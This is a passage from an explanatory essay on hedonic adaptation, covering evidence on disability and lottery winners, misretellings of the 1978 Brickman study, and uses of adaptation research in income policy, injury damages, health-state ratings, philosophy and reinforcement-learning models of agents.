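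The type of disability probably matters too. A spinal cord injury happens suddenly and then often stays much the same, whereas many people in the panels had illnesses that came on gradually and could keep getting worse. The psychologists Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein suggested in 1999 that people adapt better to a stable condition than to a deteriorating one. The British panel offers only weak evidence on this, because just ten people in it became disabled through accidents and stayed disabled. Their satisfaction fell by nearly two points, then recovered slightly more than half of that within two years, but in so small a group the recovery could easily be chance.

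*Impact of the timing, type and severity of disability* found that, among 24,036 disabled Canadians, people with more severe disabilities were less happy, but happiness did not depend on the type of physical disability. People born with a disability also tended to be happier than people who acquired one later, possibly because they had no earlier life without a disability to compare with, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

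Life satisfaction may also take longer to recover after a spinal cord injury than most studies last. In a New Zealand study, *Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury*, 67% of participants were satisfied with their lives at 18 months and 78% at ten years. This is some evidence of slow improvement, but the study has no figure from before the injury, so it cannot show how much of the loss remained.

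### Whether a "3" still means the same thing

All of these studies rely on people using the rating scale consistently. A life that a man would have rated 3 out of 5 before he was paralysed might get a 4 from him afterwards, because he now compares himself with other patients or imagines a worse life as a 0. Health researchers call this recalibration, and it would make ratings rise even if nobody felt better.

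Oswald and Powdthavee concede that there is probably no way to rule this out. Their main reply is that people with long-standing disabilities still give lower ratings, which they consider inconsistent with a fundamental change in how people use the scale. This is evidence against complete rescaling, but partial rescaling could produce some or all of the 30% to 50% recovery and still leave the ratings below their old level.

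They also found a recovery in scores on the GHQ, the questionnaire about strain that Gardner and Oswald used. Its questions about sleep and concentration ought to be harder to reinterpret than a question about life as a whole, but people answer many GHQ questions by comparing themselves with how they usually are. Someone who has slept badly for two years can therefore truthfully answer that they are losing no more sleep than usual.

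Other people's opinions are a better check on self-ratings. Diener and Diener cite research from 1990 in which friends of wheelchair users supported the users' positive accounts of their lives, and the users remembered more good events than bad ones. Friends may make allowances too, but a count of good and bad events depends less on how someone interprets a rating scale. In an analysis of about 5,000 people from the European survey that Kohler and Vanhoutte used, life satisfaction recovered somewhat as time passed after the onset of a disability, but people's ratings of their own health did not. If they had simply become more generous with every scale, both should have risen. They may still have lowered their standards for life satisfaction alone.

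Recalibration does little to support the hedonic treadmill theory. If disabled people rate their lives more generously than they used to, their true loss is larger and their recovery smaller than the panel data indicate.

### The 2006 revisions to the treadmill

Diener, Lucas and Scollon used the early disability results, along with much other evidence, to argue for five revisions to treadmill theory. They replaced Brickman and Campbell's neutral point with a mildly positive level, because about three quarters of the samples in an earlier review reported more pleasant than unpleasant feelings. They also argued that this level differs between people, partly because of inborn temperament. Identical twins raised apart are much more alike in well-being than fraternal twins raised apart.

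They also argued that a person may have several set points, because different parts of well-being can move separately. In an Australian panel study, changes in satisfaction with work and with marriage correlated at 0.48 over eight years. Squaring this gives 0.23, so changes in one accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in changes in the other.

The remaining two revisions weaken the original theory the most. One is that set points can change. In a German sample, Diener and colleagues compared people's average satisfaction in the first and last five years of a 17-year period. It had changed significantly for 24% of them, and by about two standard deviations or more for 9%. The other is that people differ in how far they adapt to the same event. On average, Germans soon adapted to marriage, but only because people who stayed happier for years balanced out people who became less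 happy.

The revised theory fits the evidence on disability much better than the original did, but it rules out much less. If set points can move and vary between people and between measures, almost any pattern of ratings is compatible with a set point. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, discuss an even looser version, in which genes give each person a range of possible levels instead of a single point.

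It is also hard to tell whether a person's set point has fallen or something is keeping them below an unchanged one. Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, simulated people who each had a fixed set point for well-being and experienced changes in income. Some still settled permanently at a different level because they kept comparing themselves with others. A paralysed person who is still less satisfied after seven years might have a lower set point, or might have the same one but be kept below it by a continuing problem, such as a bathroom they can't get into.

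Studying people whose bad circumstances end can help separate these explanations. If their set point has dropped, they should stay less happy. There is some sign of this with unemployment, since Lucas found that people did not fully recover even after they got a new job. The limited evidence so far suggests that people do recover when a disability ends. The older Europeans whose difficulties were temporary returned to their earlier level, and in Oswald and Powdthavee's fixed-effects estimates, people who had been disabled for the previous three years but no longer were had lost 0.055 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

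## How the study is retold and what is argued from it

Most people who know about the 1978 study learned of it from someone else's summary. The most popular summary, which the Harvard psychologist Dan Gilbert gave at the TED conference in 2004, got the main result wrong. According to the transcript, Amara's *The surprising science of happiness*, Gilbert asked the audience to imagine winning $314 million or becoming paraplegic. He showed a chart that matched their expectations, then admitted he had made it up. He followed it with a second chart, which he called the data, and said that a year after the event winners and paraplegics are "equally happy with their lives".

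About ten years later, Gilbert wrote that he had misstated the facts and that winners and controls were both "slightly happier than paraplegics" (quoted in Collins, 2018, *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?*). He said in Nesterak's *TED All-Stars*, "I got it wrong," and that somebody reminded him of it once a day. He had prepared the talk by arranging old lecture slides on the plane to California, with no idea that millions of people would watch it. By November 2018 it had more than 16 million views.

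"Slightly" still understates the gap. Winners rated their happiness 1.04 points higher than the victims rated theirs, or about 0.9 standard deviations if individual answers had the standard deviation of 1.14 points estimated earlier.

Gilbert conceded that the study's findings were "rather weak and inconclusive" but defended his broader point, writing that better studies had since confirmed the unexpected power of hedonic adaptation. That is fair if he means that people recover more than outsiders expect. But later studies don't support the claim that winners and paraplegics end up equally happy, because they found lasting gains among some winners and only partial recovery from disability. The 1978 study was also an odd choice to illustrate what he calls the impact bias, the tendency to expect good and bad outcomes to differ more than they do, because it included no forecasts from outsiders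 and so couldn't measure that bias.

Collins also asks whether Gilbert invented the numbers in the second chart, which puts both groups at 50 on a scale that runs up to 70. The interviewers used a scale from 0 to 5, and rescaling can't make two different averages equal. If the winners' 4.00 becomes 50, the victims' 2.96 becomes 37. The passages Collins quotes from the correction don't explain the chart's numbers. Gilbert may have carried over a rough sketch from an earlier lecture, but he told the audience it was data.

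The talk changed other details too. It described everyone as a year past their win or injury, but some of the victims had been injured only weeks before they were interviewed. Its imaginary jackpot was more than 300 times the largest real prize. It also left out how few people the researchers had interviewed and that the victims were still in rehabilitation.

The error predates the talk. In *Is Happiness Relative?* (1991), the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven listed "sensational claims" about happiness that he thought untrue. One, which he credited to Brickman, was that paralysed accident victims are no less happy than lottery winners, but Brickman had not found this. The think tank Hot or Cool makes a similar mistake when it reports "similar moderate levels of life satisfaction" in all the groups.

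Retellings also misreport the results on everyday pleasure. The New Republic's *Does Winning the Lottery Make You Happier?* correctly reports that the victims were less happy overall, but adds that both victims and non-winners enjoyed everyday activities more than winners did. The victims' average was only 0.15 points above the winners'. The law professors Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007) make the opposite error in *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*. They see "no meaningful difference" between any of the groups, although winners scored significantly lower than controls.

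In August 2026, the Taiwanese site NOWnews still cited Gilbert as an authority on jackpots, crediting him with the finding that the joy of a huge win lasts only a year (沈, 2026, *中100億樂透能爽多久？*, "How long does the thrill of a 10-billion jackpot last?").

### Whether higher incomes can make people happier

Brickman had drawn political conclusions from adaptation seven years before he published the lottery study. *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society* (Brickman and Campbell, 1971) presented no new data on happiness. Luhmann and Intelisano quote its description of pleasure as "by its very nature transient" and, as a goal, "an ever-receding illusion". The only escape it offered was "abandoning all evaluative judgments".

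Applied to income, the argument is that people judge their earnings against what they are used to and what others earn. When everyone's income rises, both standards rise too, and once they catch up, people are no happier than before, so a government can't produce lasting happiness through economic growth. Diener and colleagues say the treadmill implies more generally that efforts to raise happiness are "doomed to failure".

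The hedonic treadmill applies to losses as well as gains, and to more than income. If adaptation were complete, a government could let incomes collapse or stop preventing spinal injuries without doing lasting harm to happiness. Many people like the conclusion that money doesn't matter and would reject the same conclusion about paralysis, but the popular version of the 1978 study supports both equally.

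The Swedish winners were still more satisfied with their lives years later, which is evidence against complete adaptation to money. Easterlin (2003), in *Explaining happiness*, defends a narrower position that is harder to refute. He accepts that disability, marriage and divorce have lasting effects on happiness, but argues that extra income does not, because people adapt to it and compare themselves with others. Lottery studies are a poor test of comparison because a winner becomes richer than the neighbours, whereas economic growth can't make everyone richer than their neighbours. The Dutch researchers did find that people whose neighbours won were no less happy, but those prizes were fairly small.

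Economic growth can still help people somewhat even if the treadmill theory is right. Suppose incomes rise by 2% a year, and each year people get used to half of the gap between their income and their adaptation level, the income they are used to. The gap just after each rise settles at about 4%, because 2% remains from the year before and the new rise adds another 2%. People would stay slightly ahead of what they were used to for as long as growth continued. They would be happier than in an economy that had stopped growing, though their happiness would not keep increasing.

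How a country spends its money may matter more than how fast its economy grows. In *How not to buy happiness* (2004), the economist Robert Frank asks whether people would be no happier with a cleaner environment, more time off or fewer everyday hassles. He argues that more wealth would help "provided it were spent in certain ways". In *Illusory Losses* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that growth may also bring social gains that happiness ratings miss. Both points are compatible with a good deal of adaptation, and a study of 22 lottery winners in Illinois provides little evidence about either.

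### Damages for injury

Many American states let juries compensate an injured person for lost enjoyment of life, in addition to medical bills and pain. Lawyers call these payments hedonic damages. Bagenstos and Schlanger describe a Texas case in which an escalator cut off some of a boy's toes. The boy testified that he could do everything he used to do, and the appeal court acknowledged that he was a happy child who played many sports. It still upheld $1.5 million for future impairment, partly because running would be harder and he might one day limp. The parties later settled.

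Bagenstos and Schlanger want courts to stop awarding hedonic damages for disabling injuries. They argue that most people enjoy life about as much as before after adjusting to a disability, while jurors without disabilities expect the opposite. If damages should match the harm people suffer, these awards mostly pay for a loss that didn't happen. Bagenstos and Schlanger would still make defendants pay for pain, medical care, equipment, personal assistance and lost opportunities, and they think total payments might even rise.

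They also worry that the lawsuit itself does harm. A plaintiff who has to testify repeatedly that life is less enjoyable may come to believe it, much as people claiming disability benefits may become convinced they cannot work after spending months proving it.

They call the 1978 study a classic but admit that it "hardly offered definitive proof", and rely mainly on later research. Even so, "about as much as before" is more than the panel studies support. Suppose a jury assumes that a severe disability lowers life satisfaction by 0.60 points, the initial fall that Oswald and Powdthavee estimated, and that the loss stays the same for 30 years. The total loss is then 18 point-years. The table compares this total with the totals under two kinds of adaptation, both assumed to happen steadily over the first three years.

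| Course of the loss | Total over 30 years | Share of the jury's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.60 | 18.0 | 100% |
| Falls to 0.41, then stays there | 12.6 | 70% |
| Falls to zero | 0.9 | 5% |

If damages were proportional to lost satisfaction, partial adaptation would justify cutting the award by about 30%, while the hedonic treadmill would justify cutting it by 95%. Oswald and Powdthavee call their own calculations illustrative, and this one is even more so, but it shows how much the award would depend on whether adaptation is complete.

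Bagenstos and Schlanger argue that most of the remaining loss comes from how society treats disabled people. They cite an analysis of 29 studies in which people with spinal cord injuries reported a lower quality of life than others, but the severity of the impairment made very little difference. Family involvement, work, mobility and social integration mattered more. Damages for lost opportunities could pay for some of these. The British data partly support their argument, but changes in employment or income explained less than half of the losses.

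They raise the hardest case for their proposal, a talented amateur pianist who loses both hands and would get nothing for the lost joy of playing. They reply that the law already leaves many real losses uncompensated, such as grief over the wrongful death of a close friend. They also doubt that jurors could tell the pianist's case from the boy's. They admit that this is paternalistic towards plaintiffs who really are less happy. Anyone who thinks the defendant owes the pianist for her particular loss will find that hard to accept.

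Sunstein has a better answer for the pianist. He agrees that juries are likely to overestimate unhappiness, and thinks this is largely because a trial makes everyone focus on an injury that the injured person doesn't think about most of the time. He makes exceptions for conditions that people can't help noticing, such as chronic pain, anxiety and depression. He would also award "capability damages" for what a person can no longer do, even if they are as happy as before. The pianist would then have a claim however well she adapted, though juries would still have to put a price on her hands without having lived with the injury.

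Another objection is that damages based on lost happiness may be too low to deter companies from carelessness. Before an accident, people would demand a huge sum to accept paralysis, but after adapting, they might ask for much less to make up for their lost happiness. Bagenstos and Schlanger reply that economists usually want injurers to pay for the actual harm they cause. But the happiness data can't establish which figure measures that harm, and Bagenstos and Schlanger accept that either plausibly could.

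Masur, Bronsteen and Buccafusco (2008), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Settlement of Civil Lawsuits*, make a more modest argument from adaptation. They predict that injured plaintiffs will feel much better within two years than they expected, so they will want less money to feel fairly compensated and will be more likely to settle.

Swedloff (2008), in *Accounting for Happiness in Civil Settlements*, asks whether courts should encourage settlements after people have adapted. Huang (2008), in *Emotional Adaptation and Lawsuit Settlements*, objects that some events permanently change a person's set point, and cites evidence on long-term disability. Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2009), in *Describing the Effect of Adaptation on Settlement*, reply that the criticisms "miss the mark" and misdescribe many of their arguments.

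Huang's objection only partly weakens the prediction, which depends on people adapting a good deal, not completely. The prediction also depends on plaintiffs lowering their demands as they feel better. Studies of happiness alone can't establish that, because someone who is cheerful again can still want the full amount from the company that hurt them.

### Who should rate a state of health

Health services face a similar problem when they compare treatments. Many count quality-adjusted life years, which give each year of life a weight, usually between 0 (as bad as being dead) and 1 (full health). The weights depend on who is asked to rate each state of health. Bagenstos and Schlanger report that people without disabilities consistently rate life with a disability lower than disabled people rate their own lives. They cite a review of more than a dozen studies in which health professionals also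 gave lower ratings than disabled people did.

The argument for asking patients is that they know what the condition is like, while other people imagine the loss and overlook the rest of daily life. By this reasoning, health policy based on the public's ratings repeats that mistake. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch criticized Oregon's plan for rationing health care, which used a public survey, on similar grounds. For the opposing view, Bagenstos and Schlanger cite a 1998 book in which John McKie, Peter Singer and colleagues argue that disabled people's adaptation shouldn't be used in assessing their quality of life.

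When patients rate a condition as less severe than the public does, using their ratings raises the calculated value of keeping people with the condition alive and lowers the value of curing or preventing it. Suppose, for example, that the public gives it a weight of 0.5 and patients give it 0.8. Ten more years of life for someone with the condition are then worth 5 quality-adjusted years by the public's rating and 8 by the patients'. Curing it for ten years is worth 5 by the public's rating but only 2 by the patients'. A health service could use different ratings for different decisions, but it would need a reason other than preferring the results.

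The wording of the question also matters. The dialysis patients whose moods hardly differed from those of healthy people still rated their health as much worse. Dialysis will therefore look like a serious burden if a health service asks such patients about their health, but like almost no burden if it asks about their mood. The service has to decide whether it is trying to improve health or mood before it can decide whom to ask.

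### Whether a contented person can be badly off

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1984 that long deprivation teaches people to hope for less, which makes them easier to satisfy. Bagenstos and Schlanger quote his account of the "underdog" who gets so used to a burden that he overlooks it, until the horrors of his life "look less terrible in the metric of utilities" (utility here means something like satisfaction). The contentment of deprived people is therefore poor evidence that their lives are going well, and a government that relied on it could neglect those who most need help.

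Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that have shrunk to fit a person's options. Some critics think it is undemocratic to discount these preferences. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that a person's preference counts because it is theirs, wherever it came from.

Bagenstos and Schlanger accept that preferences can adapt in this way, but they point out that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss almost everything disabled people say about their own lives. They quote the psychologist Carolyn Vash, who wrote of accepting her partial paralysis that the things she had lost "wouldn't have mattered even if I could still have done them". Many disabled people say they would refuse a risk-free cure because they fear they would no longer be the same person. Bagenstos and Schlanger conclude that anyone who calls a preference adaptive should then investigate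 whether to trust it, and that Sen's followers too often fail to do so.

The philosopher Jon Elster offers one way to conduct that inquiry. He distinguishes preferences that come from resignation from those that come from learning or deliberate effort. Vash had lived with and without paralysis and could explain what had changed, so her contentment looks more like learning. Someone who has never been allowed to go to school can't make that comparison, but neither can someone born with a disability, and it would be unfair to ignore their view of their life for that reason alone. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that standard studies of adaptation consider too few mental states. Someone who has built a new life can give the same happiness rating, say 4 out of 5, as someone who has given up on their old one.

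Sen's worry is weaker where adaptation is incomplete. People who become disabled rate their lives lower for years afterwards, so their answers reflect the loss. The panel studies reveal much less about people who have been poor or oppressed since childhood, because they have no earlier, better period to compare with.

Even if paralysed people did become exactly as happy as before, this would show only that paralysis causes no lasting loss of happiness. Concluding that it leaves them no worse off also requires assuming that happiness is all that matters in a life, which no survey can establish.

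### Models of artificial agents

Researchers have also used the study in work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness as its latest reward, plus the discounted value of the future it now expects, minus the value it expected before. An agent that knows its environment perfectly gets what it expects on average, so its average happiness is zero. Daswani and Leike compare this to people returning to a baseline after a win or an accident. They cite Diener and colleagues among the evidence, although Diener and colleagues argue that people often don't return. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, repeats the finding that lottery winners are no happier than other people and enjoy ordinary events less. He uses it to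 support a model of agents that seek pleasant surprises and lose interest in a goal once they have reached it.

In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on people who don't need a job, as a guide to a future in which AI does most of the work. They found that the vast majority of lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. They take this as a sign that people value work for more than the pay.
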